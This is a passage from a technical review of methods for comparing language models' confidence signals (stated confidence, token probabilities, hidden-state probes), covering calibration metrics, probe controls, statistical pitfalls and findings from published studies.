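with $a$ and $c$ fitted to correctness labels. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two probes with four signals computed from the model's outputs. Before scaling, a small neural-network probe had the lowest ECE of the six. After scaling, three of the output-based signals had a lower ECE than either probe. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, but only just, at 0.184 against 0.187 for the next best signal.

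Platt scaling does not change how a signal ranks answers unless $a$ is negative, so it makes comparisons of calibration fairer but not comparisons of discrimination. The probe still has the advantage of thousands of weights fitted to labelled examples, as it did when Mahaut and colleagues ranked it first among five methods. A stricter comparison lets the model itself learn from such examples.

Sarfati and colleagues did this for mathematics by training Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence and then fitting a calibration curve to the stated values. They tested all the confidence measures on 580 solutions to competition problems. The probe still discriminated best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, a token score over the whole response. But it lost its advantage in calibration, with an ECE of 0.143 against 0.125 for the recalibrated stated confidence.

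Xi and colleagues closed most of the calibration gap between a model's stated confidence and its probe by fine-tuning the model, a Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, to state the probe's scores. On TriviaQA, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024, close to the probe's 0.015. On three other sets of factual questions, the average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113, compared with 0.056 for the probe.

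A probe should be compared with a model's token logits as well as its answers, because the answers alone can understate how much information the outputs contain. Villuri and colleagues asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964, while the difference between its logits for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions but was always positive, so the model never answered "NO". Moving the cutoff by one constant, fitted on other arguments, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, compared with 90% for the probe. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.980 for the logit difference and 0.989 for the probe.

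The gap is larger in some other settings. *Inside-Out* (2025) scored candidate answers to factual questions and found that a probe beat every output-based score in all 12 combinations of three models and four types of fact. The probe's average lead was 57% in a Gemma model but 14% in a Llama model, where P(True) came close to it.

### Before and after the solution

Kale used probes to study how information about correctness changes while a model answers. Before attempting a problem, five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters estimated their chance of solving it. They then answered it and rated their answers. Kale saved the hidden state at the end of each confidence prompt and trained a separate probe to predict correctness at each stage. The table gives the probe's score minus the stated confidence's score at the same stage, so a negative difference in ECE and a positive difference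 in AUROC favour the probe.

| Domain | ECE, before | AUROC, before | ECE, after | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Logic | −0.20 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |

The ECE results are weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Kale chose the examples so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65%, and kept the same mix in the training and test data. Predicting the training accuracy for every question would therefore give an ECE near zero. On mathematics, the probes' ECE was much worse, at about 0.22 even after the solution.

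The AUROC results are more informative, since a constant prediction scores 0.5. The probes' AUROC rose from 0.70 before the solution to 0.76 after it on factual recall, from 0.63 to 0.72 on logic, and from 0.63 to 0.67 on mathematics. Some of the increase may come from visible features of the answer, which only the hidden state after the solution can reflect.

Kale also trained a ridge regression to predict the later probe's output from the earlier hidden state. Once trained, the regression doesn't need the model's answer. Its AUROC fell between those of the two probes, at 0.73, 0.70 and 0.65. The later probe's graded scores seem to be a better training target than right-or-wrong labels. But because the regression was trained to match those scores, its agreement with the later probe can't show that the model's confidence stayed the same while it answered.

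### Controls

A probe can reach a high AUROC for reasons that have little to do with the model's uncertainty, and each of the usual controls tests for a different reason.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A classifier that receives only the text | The probe is picking up the topic, length or wording |
| Shuffled labels | The score is due to chance or a flaw in the evaluation |
| A probe on the embedding layer, before any computation | Information about the label leaked into the saved states |
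| Keeping all samples of a question on the same side of the split | The probe recognizes questions from its training data |
| A new dataset | The probe learned the quirks of one benchmark |

The text-only baseline is often the hardest to beat. One common version, TF-IDF, represents a text by its word counts, with more weight on rare words. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests on factual questions, it matched most of the probes at the layer where the probes first became informative. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, but improved predictions of whether a model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. Hidden states had a clearer advantage for code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*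 (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a program will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

The baseline should receive all the text that the model had processed when the researcher read the hidden state. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that states from 48 tokens into the reply added about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that included features of the question. But when a TF-IDF classifier received the same 48 tokens and had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it chose correctly 76% of the time, against 71% for the probe. Villuri and colleagues' writing task shows the same problem with states read after the answer. Ten visible features, including length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while the probe reached 0.818. The models mostly failed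 by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text.

An ordinary label shuffle doesn't detect such confounds, because it also removes the link between the labels and the text. Researchers can instead shuffle the labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used states from different positions in a reasoning chain to predict whether the model would succeed. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves those rates. The real probes beat probes trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had learned more than position.

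The embedding control works because the last token of the prompt is usually the same for every question. Its vector before the first layer then contains no information about the question, so a probe on it should have an AUROC near 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues excluded one model-task combination because this probe reached 0.634.

Grouping by question matters for scoring as well as for splitting the data. Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and also computed the AUROC using only comparisons between answers to the same question. This within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for the other model, well below the overall values and no better than counting how often each answer appeared. The probe mostly identified which questions the model could answer. If stated confidence does the same, it can agree closely with the probe across questions even when neither separates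 right from wrong answers to the same question.

Xi and colleagues trained their probe only on TriviaQA, and its ECE was still lower than that of stated confidence on new datasets. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 0.014 against 0.529 on a set of questions about named entities, and 0.075 against 0.661 on SimpleQA. But the model got only 6.6% of the SimpleQA answers right, so a constant confidence of zero would have had an ECE of 0.066, lower than the probe's. Transfer is worse across larger changes of subject. Kale's pre-solution predictors gave no consistent improvement when trained on one domain and tested on another, such as factual recall followed by mathematics. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that token log-probabilities, which require no training, transferred to new datasets where trained estimators failed.

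### Decoding information does not show that the model uses it

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that someone with labelled data can extract information from the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state represents that a question is about a little-known film. If the model usually gets such questions wrong, a probe can predict its errors from the film's obscurity, even if no later layer uses that obscurity to lower the model's confidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes the underlying point that whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the answer, and the model need not represent the relation between the two at all.

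*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect whether a model was working from corrupted input, but the paper notes that detecting this state does not mean one can predict what the model will do.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the information probes can decode from Gemma 3 27B's hidden states affects the confidence it states. Changing the hidden state at the line break just after the answer changed the confidence the model later stated. Probes could also decode correctness and stated confidence from the next token, but changing the state there had almost no effect. Similarly, a probe at the colon just before the answer explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, but changing the state there did not change the confidence the model stated.

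## Computing agreement without being misled

Comparing signals starts with a table that has one row per answer and one column per signal. Different statistics computed from the same table can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the signals agree.

### Six questions by hand

Suppose a model answers six questions and a researcher records these (invented) values.

| Question | Stated confidence | Token score | Probe | Answer |
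|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | right |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | right |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | wrong |

The usual measure of association is the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line. For two signals $x$ and $y$ with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, let $u_i=x_i-\bar x$ and $v_i=y_i-\bar y$ be their deviations from those means on question $i$. The correlation is then

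$$r_{xy}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on how the signals order the questions. Equal values share the average of their ranks. Ranked from lowest to highest, the stated values have ranks 5, 2.5, 5, 2.5, 5 and 1, and the token scores have ranks 6, 3, 5, 2, 4 and 1. The mean rank is 3.5 for both, so the numerator is 15 and the sums of squared deviations are 15 and 17.5. The Spearman correlation is $15/\sqrt{15\times17.5}=0.93$.

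The mean signed gap, which averages $x_i-y_i$, and the mean absolute gap, which averages $|x_i-y_i|$, both measure magnitude agreement. Stated confidence is higher than the token score on every question, by 0.05, 0.30, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50, so both gaps are 0.29.

For decision agreement, take a cutoff of 0.5. All six stated values and four of the token scores are above it, so the two signals lead to the same decision on four of the six questions. Cohen's kappa compares this share, $p_o$, with the share $p_e$ that unrelated decisions with the same frequencies would produce:

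$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A signal that is always above the cutoff would match the token score's decisions on four of six questions, regardless of what the signal is based on. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, then equals the observed agreement, $p_o$, so kappa is 0.

Cross-signal ECE adapts expected calibration error (ECE) by putting the second signal in the place of accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues did in one of their analyses. It sorts the questions into bins by the first signal and averages the distance between the two means:

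$$\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar x_m-\bar y_m\bigr|$$

With ten equal-width bins, five of the six stated values fall in the top bin, where the means are 0.93 and 0.68. The sixth question is alone in its bin, with values of 0.80 and 0.30. The result is $\frac56(0.25)+\frac16(0.50)=0.29$, the same as the mean gap. The two differ when a bin contains both positive and negative gaps, because these cancel. Cross-signal ECE between the token score and the probe is 0.13 with ten bins but 0.10 with two.

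| Pair | Pearson | Spearman | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Same side of 0.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and token | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Token and probe | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Stated and probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 3 of 6 | 0 |

Stated confidence and the token score agree best by correlation, but the token score and the probe agree best by gaps or decisions. None of these statistics shows which signal is most useful for catching errors. The AUROC is 0.72 for stated confidence, 0.89 for the token score and 1 for the probe, so the pair with the highest correlation includes the signal that is worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. That correlation is high partly because stated confidence and the token score share a mistake. Both rank the wrong answer to question 5 above the right answer to question 2.

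### Ties, ceilings and cutoffs

Six questions with three distinct stated values already contain many ties, and real data often contain more. Many textbooks give a shortcut for the Spearman correlation based on the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each question. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, which compares stated confidence with token probabilities in machine translation, prints it too (*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026)):

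$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The shortcut is exact only without ties. In the six-question example, the error is small (0.929 instead of 0.926). But if a model states 0.95 for every question and the other signal has no ties, the shortcut always gives 0.5, however many questions there are. The true correlation is undefined, because a constant signal doesn't rank the questions. Using the Pearson formula on average ranks is safer. Breaking ties by row order in a file is also risky, since sorting the file differently can change the result.

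When many stated values tie at the top of the scale, a correlation may also depend on only a few answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions each. On average, 91.7% of the stated values were 95 or higher. The AUROC of stated confidence still ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, mostly because of the few lower values. Cacioli also tried to predict stated confidence from token log-probabilities. The R² on held-out questions averaged −0.60 across models, but the median was 0.06. One model, whose stated confidence hardly varied, scored −4.61 and pulled the average down.

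Cacioli therefore checks each signal before computing anything else. A signal fails if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of its values are on the same side of 0.5. A model whose signal fails may still have other information about its uncertainty. In the same data, the seven models' average confidence on a question had a correlation of 0.50 with how easy the question was.

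The choice of cutoffs can also change the measured agreement. A common analysis splits both signals at 0.5 and names the four combinations, such as "overclaiming" for high stated confidence with a low token score. In the six-question example, questions 4 and 6 fall into that category and no question falls into the opposite one. If each signal is instead split at its own median, which is 0.925 for stated confidence and 0.65 for the token score, questions 1, 3 and 5 are above the median on both signals and the other three are below it on both. Kappa is then 1, which means perfect agreement, and the overclaiming category is empty. Between the token score and the probe, the same change lowers kappa from 0.67 to 0.33.

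Disagreement at a cutoff of 0.5 is real and matters if a deployed system will apply that cutoff to both signals. Otherwise, the categories it creates mostly reflect where the signals lie on the scale, as Ghosh and colleagues concluded about a tenfold imbalance between two such categories in their data. Plotting agreement over a range of cutoffs, next to a histogram of the gaps between the two signals, shows whether the disagreement mostly reflects the choice of cutoff.

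### Pooling different tasks

Researchers often combine datasets to get a larger sample, but this can create a correlation that exists in none of the individual datasets. Suppose a model answers four questions from an easy task and four from a hard one.

| Task | Stated confidence | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 |
| Hard | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |

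Within each task, a higher stated confidence goes with a higher token score as often as with a lower one, so the correlation is 0. But over all eight questions, the Pearson correlation is 0.96. Each signal's variance is 0.0625 between the tasks plus 0.0025 within them. The signals vary together only between the tasks, so their correlation is $0.0625/0.065=0.96$. Using ranks doesn't solve the problem, since the pooled Spearman correlation is still 0.80.

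Both signals can separate easy tasks from hard ones here, which could help someone with a single review queue for all tasks but not a user who asks only one kind of question. The remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each combination of model and dataset, then report the average and the spread. The correlation between the group averages belongs in a separate row because it can be much higher, as it was for Zhang and colleagues (0.48 between averages, 0.135 across questions).

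Pooling can also hide a disagreement. If stated confidence is 0.3 above the token score on one dataset and 0.3 below it on another of the same size, the pooled signed gap is 0.

### Noise and repeated elicitation

A low correlation may mean only that one of the signals is noisy. The reliability of a signal is the share of its variance across questions that would remain if noise were removed. If the noise in two signals is independent, the observed correlation is

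$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x\,\text{rel}_y}$$

Suppose the true correlation between stated confidence and a token score is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. The observed correlation will be about $0.8\times\sqrt{0.4}=0.51$. Spearman's correction for attenuation recovers the 0.8 by dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{0.4}$, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

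Researchers can estimate the reliability of stated confidence by holding each answer fixed, asking for the confidence again in a new conversation, and correlating the two sets of replies across questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test–retest reliability, which repeats the same prompt, from parallel-forms reliability, which uses a reworded one. At temperature 0, repeating the same prompt will usually give nearly the same replies, though hardware rounding or an unannounced model update can change some of them. A near-perfect correlation in that case does not show how much the wording affects the replies. Test–retest reliability is enough for a claim about the confidence that one particular prompt elicits, but a claim about the model's confidence in general needs parallel-forms reliability.

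The other signals need different kinds of repeats. Token scores barely change when a researcher scores the same text twice. In Kim and Kang's data, identical answers in the same context differed by at most 0.010, and the differences came from how the program grouped inputs. The meaningful repeat is therefore to score the answer in another reasonable context. A researcher can check sampling agreement by splitting the samples into two halves and correlating the results, and can check a probe by training it again on different examples.

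Repeating the confidence question also gives a baseline for gaps between signals and for decisions based on a cutoff. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate their own fixed answers to 99 trivia questions. They then paraphrased the confidence question, and also asked for the probability that the answer was *incorrect*, which they subtracted from 1. The ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a cutoff of 0.8. A mean absolute gap of 0.08 between stated confidence and another signal would thus be no larger than the gap between two versions of stated confidence.

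The correction for attenuation works badly when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, studied psychological tests that measure how well people suppress automatic responses. With realistic noise, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Testing more people only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong value, and the same would happen with more questions.

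Averaging several readings of each question is a better remedy. If one reading has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ readings with independent noise has reliability

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Four readings raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. In the example above, this would raise the observed correlation from 0.51 to 0.64, leaving a smaller correction to make. Researchers should state how many readings any reported reliability refers to.

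The correction also assumes that the noise in the two signals is unrelated. That fails when both come from the same run of a reasoning model, because an unusually confident piece of reasoning can raise both. The measured correlation is then too high, and dividing by the square root makes it higher still. A study of yeast genes, *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, estimates the true correlation from two repeats of each measurement, using all four pairings of one measurement with the other. With language models, pairing the stated confidence from one run with the token score from another avoids the shared noise, provided both runs gave the same answer.

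### Holding correctness fixed

Two signals that both predict errors will correlate with each other for that reason alone. To see whether they share anything else, a researcher can compute the correlation separately among right and wrong answers, or use a partial correlation. With $c$ as the correctness label (1 or 0),

$$r_{xy\cdot c}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

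In the six-question example, this lowers the Pearson correlation between the token score and the probe from 0.83 to 0.63. The correlation between stated confidence and the token score stays at 0.87, so almost none of that correlation comes from correctness.

The remaining agreement may not reflect a shared sense of uncertainty. A right-or-wrong label is a crude measure of difficulty because it doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from an answer the model gives every time. The share of correct answers over many samples is a finer control. Both signals may also respond to visible features of the question. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) studies whether models delegate the questions they are unsure of, and relates these decisions to the entropy of the models' answer probabilities. Its partial correlations control for the question's topic and length and, where available, human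 ratings of difficulty. It also controls for the model's own guess about how many college-educated people would know the answer.

A researcher can hold a signal fixed instead of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* removes the part of stated confidence that calibrated token log-probabilities explain, then tests what the remainder predicts. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. Pure noise would predict neither, so the mismatch between the two signals is probably not just noise.

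### Calibrating before comparing

Two signals may differ only because they use different scales. In the six-question example, subtracting 0.29 from every stated confidence removes the mean signed gap and lowers the mean absolute gap from 0.29 to 0.14. The remaining 0.14 reflects disagreement about particular questions. In practice, a researcher would calibrate both signals on the same training questions, then compare the calibrated values on other questions.

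*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that any calibration that never reverses the order of two values, such as Platt scaling, leaves the AUROC unchanged except for ties. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC because it fits a rising step function, and all values on the same step become tied.

Calibration can also create agreement. If a signal contains no information about correctness, the best calibrated value for every question is the average accuracy, so two such signals will match perfectly. Calibrating each dataset separately has a similar effect on pooled results, because it moves both signals to that dataset's accuracy, which brings back the pooling error. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, this raised a pooled correlation from 0.086 to 0.83. The raw gap is what matters to users who see the stated number, so it belongs in the report alongside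 the calibrated gap.

### What a low calibration error can hide

Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. The Murphy decomposition separates the two by splitting the score into three parts. For groups $k$ of answers with the same confidence $p_k$, where $w_k$ is the share of answers in the group, $\bar y_k$ is the group's accuracy and $\bar y$ is the overall accuracy,

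$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

"Reliability" here means a squared calibration error, so lower is better. The correction for noise uses the word in a different sense. Resolution measures how far accuracy varies from one confidence level to another, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the model's accuracy, so it is the same for every signal on the same answers. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the decomposition to all strictly proper scores, which a forecaster can optimize only by reporting true probabilities.

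In the six-question example, the model stated 0.95 three times and was right twice, stated 0.90 twice and was right once, and stated 0.80 once and was wrong.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $\frac36(0.95-0.67)^2+\frac26(0.90-0.50)^2+\frac16(0.80-0)^2$ | 0.20 |
| Resolution | $\frac36(0.67-0.50)^2+\frac26(0.50-0.50)^2+\frac16(0-0.50)^2$ | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty | $0.5\times0.5$ | 0.25 |

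The Brier score is 0.20 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.39. Replacing the three stated values with the accuracies 0.67, 0.50 and 0 would remove the reliability term of 0.20 and lower the score to 0.19. No recalibration can lower the score further on these answers, because it gives answers with the same stated value the same new value.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example of how much a perfectly calibrated signal can leave out. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 10% chance. If the cases are questions and a positive outcome is a correct answer, a signal that always equals 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that equals 0.9 on the first kind of question and 0.1 on the second.

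| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The two signals differ by 0.4 on every question, although both have an ECE of zero. Their mean squared gap of 0.16 equals the difference in their resolution. On the questions that Ghosh and colleagues matched, stated confidence clustered near the average accuracy after calibration, so it had a low ECE but only half the resolution of sampling agreement.

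A Brier score also needs a reference point, since low scores are easy to get when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses the Brier skill score, $(B_{\text{ref}}-B)/B_{\text{ref}}$, where $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a constant forecast equal to the average accuracy. Xi and colleagues' probe on Qwen3-14B had almost the same Brier score on TriviaQA (0.081) as on the much harder SimpleQA (0.076). The reference scores were 0.197 and 0.061, so the skill scores were 0.59 and −0.25, which means that a constant forecast beats the probe on SimpleQA by this measure too.

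When researchers group nearby values into bins instead of using each distinct value, the three parts no longer add up exactly. In Xi and colleagues' results, the discrepancy was about 0.001 for the probe and 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence, which can matter when the reliability terms are just as small.

### Missing values and intervals

Answers that lack one of the two signals drop out of the comparison, and they are rarely a random selection. In Cacioli's study, the program failed to read a confidence from 18.8% of correct replies and 10.1% of incorrect ones. At those rates, dropping the unreadable replies would make a model with a true accuracy of 60% appear to have 57.5%. Some studies set a minimum share of usable replies, such as the 80% in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026).

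Xi and colleagues repeated their analysis under three rules for handling missing scores. They first scored each signal wherever it was available, then used only questions for which every method had at least five valid scores out of ten, and finally counted every missing score as 0. The last rule keeps all the answers but treats a formatting failure as certainty that the answer is wrong. It also creates so many ties at 0 that they left out AUROC. Their ranking of the methods was largely the same under the first two rules. For decision agreement, a researcher can also calculate the lowest and highest values that the missing answers allow. If 72% of the answers have both signals and the signals agree on 80% of those, agreement over all answers is between 58% and 86%.

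To attach an interval to a difference between two signals, Kim and Kang use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw answers at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Compute both signals' scores on that sample, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The pairing matters because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. If each signal's AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. Treating the signals as independent would give 0.028 and could hide a real difference. A point estimate alone can also suggest a difference that isn't there. Meyer and colleagues had only eight or nine wrong answers per model. When they averaged stated confidence with sampling agreement, the interval for the change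 in Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC ran from −0.089 to 0.063.

If the data contain several answers to each question, the researcher should resample whole questions rather than single answers. Answers to the same question are not independent evidence, so resampling them separately would make the interval too narrow.

Intervals for ECE, the absolute gap and the reliability term need more care, because these statistics can't be negative and noise pushes them up. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) warns that resampling adds to this bias. Small samples also inflate them. Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 in ten random samples of 500. An interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration or disagreement. For an absolute gap, a better baseline than zero is the gap between two readings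 of the same signal on the same answers.

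## What comparisons on shared questions have found

Studies that compare stated confidence with token scores on the same questions mostly find a weak positive relationship, with correlations across questions ranging from about zero to a little under 0.5. The studies used different questions, rating scales and token scores, which makes it harder to tell how much of the weakness comes from the models and how much from the measurement. Some of the figures that suggest closer agreement also describe averages rather than single questions.

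### Stated confidence against token scores

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in six models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly of common sense and school science. Their token score was the probability of the chosen option's letter divided by the total for all the options. For the stated confidence, they used a second prompt that attributed the answer to "a language model" and asked how certain the model was of it. They converted the six possible replies, from "very certain" to "very uncertain", to numbers from 1 to 0.

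| Model | Spearman correlation, lowest and highest of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| GPT-3 with instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| GPT-3 with instruction tuning | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

The correlation rose with each generation of OpenAI's models, but some of the rise may only reflect whether a model could do the rating task at all. Phi-2 and Zephyr sometimes replied with an explanation, a list of the options or several labels at once, so their near-zero correlations are weak evidence about their uncertainty. The paper also marks every correlation as significant at the 0.01 level, including one of 0.00. A correlation that small would need more than 250,000 questions to reach that level, far more than any of these benchmarks contains.

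Kumar and colleagues' figures for GPT-3 with RLHF don't support their conclusion that three features of their prompt work best together: labels instead of numbers, the third-person framing, and the list of options. The full prompt averaged 0.31 over the five benchmarks, the same as a plain numerical scale. It raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.40 on one benchmark and lowered it from 0.37 to 0.26 on another, so a researcher who used only one benchmark could have concluded either that the prompt helps or that it hurts.

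In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four chat models for a short answer followed by the word "certain" or "uncertain", and compared that word with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the Spearman correlations were between 0.22 and 0.37.

Those numbers look worse than they are, because a rating with two values can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If a share $u$ of the answers carry the word "uncertain", and $A$ is the probability that a "certain" answer has a higher token score than an "uncertain" one, then in a large sample

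$$\rho=\sqrt{3u(1-u)}\,(2A-1)$$

ChatGPT wrote "uncertain" after 21% of its answers, so its correlation could not have exceeded 0.71. Its observed correlation of 0.22 corresponds to an $A$ of 0.66. Across the four models, $A$ ranged from 0.66 to 0.71, a modest association but clearly better than chance.

Ni and colleagues also sorted the questions by token score into ten equal groups and correlated the group averages. The correlations on Natural Questions rose to between 0.75 and 0.95. Averaging within a group removes most of the variation between single questions, so the higher correlations show a trend but don't show that one signal can replace the other on a particular question.

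They then used each signal to judge every answer. They tuned a cutoff for the token score on a fifth of the questions, and its judgments matched correctness on 66% to 73% of the rest, against 45% to 63% for the stated word, which had no such tuning. Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched 70% of the time, nearly as often as the tuned token score did (73%).

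The same problem undermines the finding that both signals work better on rarer facts. ChatGPT correctly named celebrities' parents 58% of the time, but when given one of those parents and asked to name a child of theirs, it was right only 13% of the time.

| Verdict on ChatGPT's answers | Matches correctness, parents | Matches correctness, children |
|---|---|---|
| Stated word | 62% | 68% |
| Token score with tuned cutoff | 77% | 88% |
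| The same verdict for every answer | 58% | 87% |

Both signals matched correctness more often on the rarer facts, but so did a constant prediction. Relative to that constant prediction, both signals did worse on those facts, and the stated word did much worse.

### Adding a probe

Mahaut and colleagues added hidden states to the comparison, using eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They measured how well each signal separates true from false, not how the signals correlate with each other. Their metric was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision (the share of accepted items that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of correct items that are accepted). An uninformative signal has an AUPRC equal to the share of correct items in the data.

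In one test, the models judged statements such as "Victor Hugo was born in France", half of them made false by swapping in another country, name or profession. Mahaut and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, on the hidden states of 54,000 such statements. It beat the mean log-probability of the statement's tokens by an average of 0.3. Only the stated confidence of one Mistral model came close to the probe.

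The other test used PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how well each signal predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The probes again predicted best, and in nearly every model the other signals were close to chance or below it. The token score covered only the question's tokens, so this result is not evidence that the token probabilities of answers are uninformative. The prompt for stated confidence also came before any answer, and asked how confident the model was that it could answer the question. Of the untrained signals, only agreement among ten sampled answers used the model's answers.

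The probes' lead shrank on new data. When Mahaut and colleagues applied the probes from the first test to statements built from PopQA, AUPRC fell by 0.15 to 0.31 in the seven models they list, leaving scores between 0.59 and 0.81, where chance is 0.5. They call this substantial generalization, a description that fits Falcon 40B (0.80) better than the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B (0.59).

Rewording affected the probes' overall scores less than their confidence in individual facts. Over about eight paraphrases of a statement, the probe's confidence hardly moved for many facts, but for some its standard deviation reached 0.5. A probe's benchmark score can therefore be stable even when its confidence in a particular claim depends heavily on the phrasing.

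### Thirty models, one question at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 16 base and 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of their ten tasks had fixed options, with at most 200 questions each. The models replied with an option and a confidence from 0 to 10, and the token score was the chosen option's probability among the available options.

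Across all combinations of model, task and prompt, average stated confidence and average token score had a correlation of 0.48. Across individual questions within a combination, the correlation averaged only 0.135, which is the figure that matters for deciding whether to trust a single answer.

Even the 0.48 correlation seems to come largely from the instruction-tuned models having higher averages on both signals than the base models. The averages correlated at 0.26 among base models alone and at −0.005 among instruction-tuned models.

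| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across questions | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance between the signals | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
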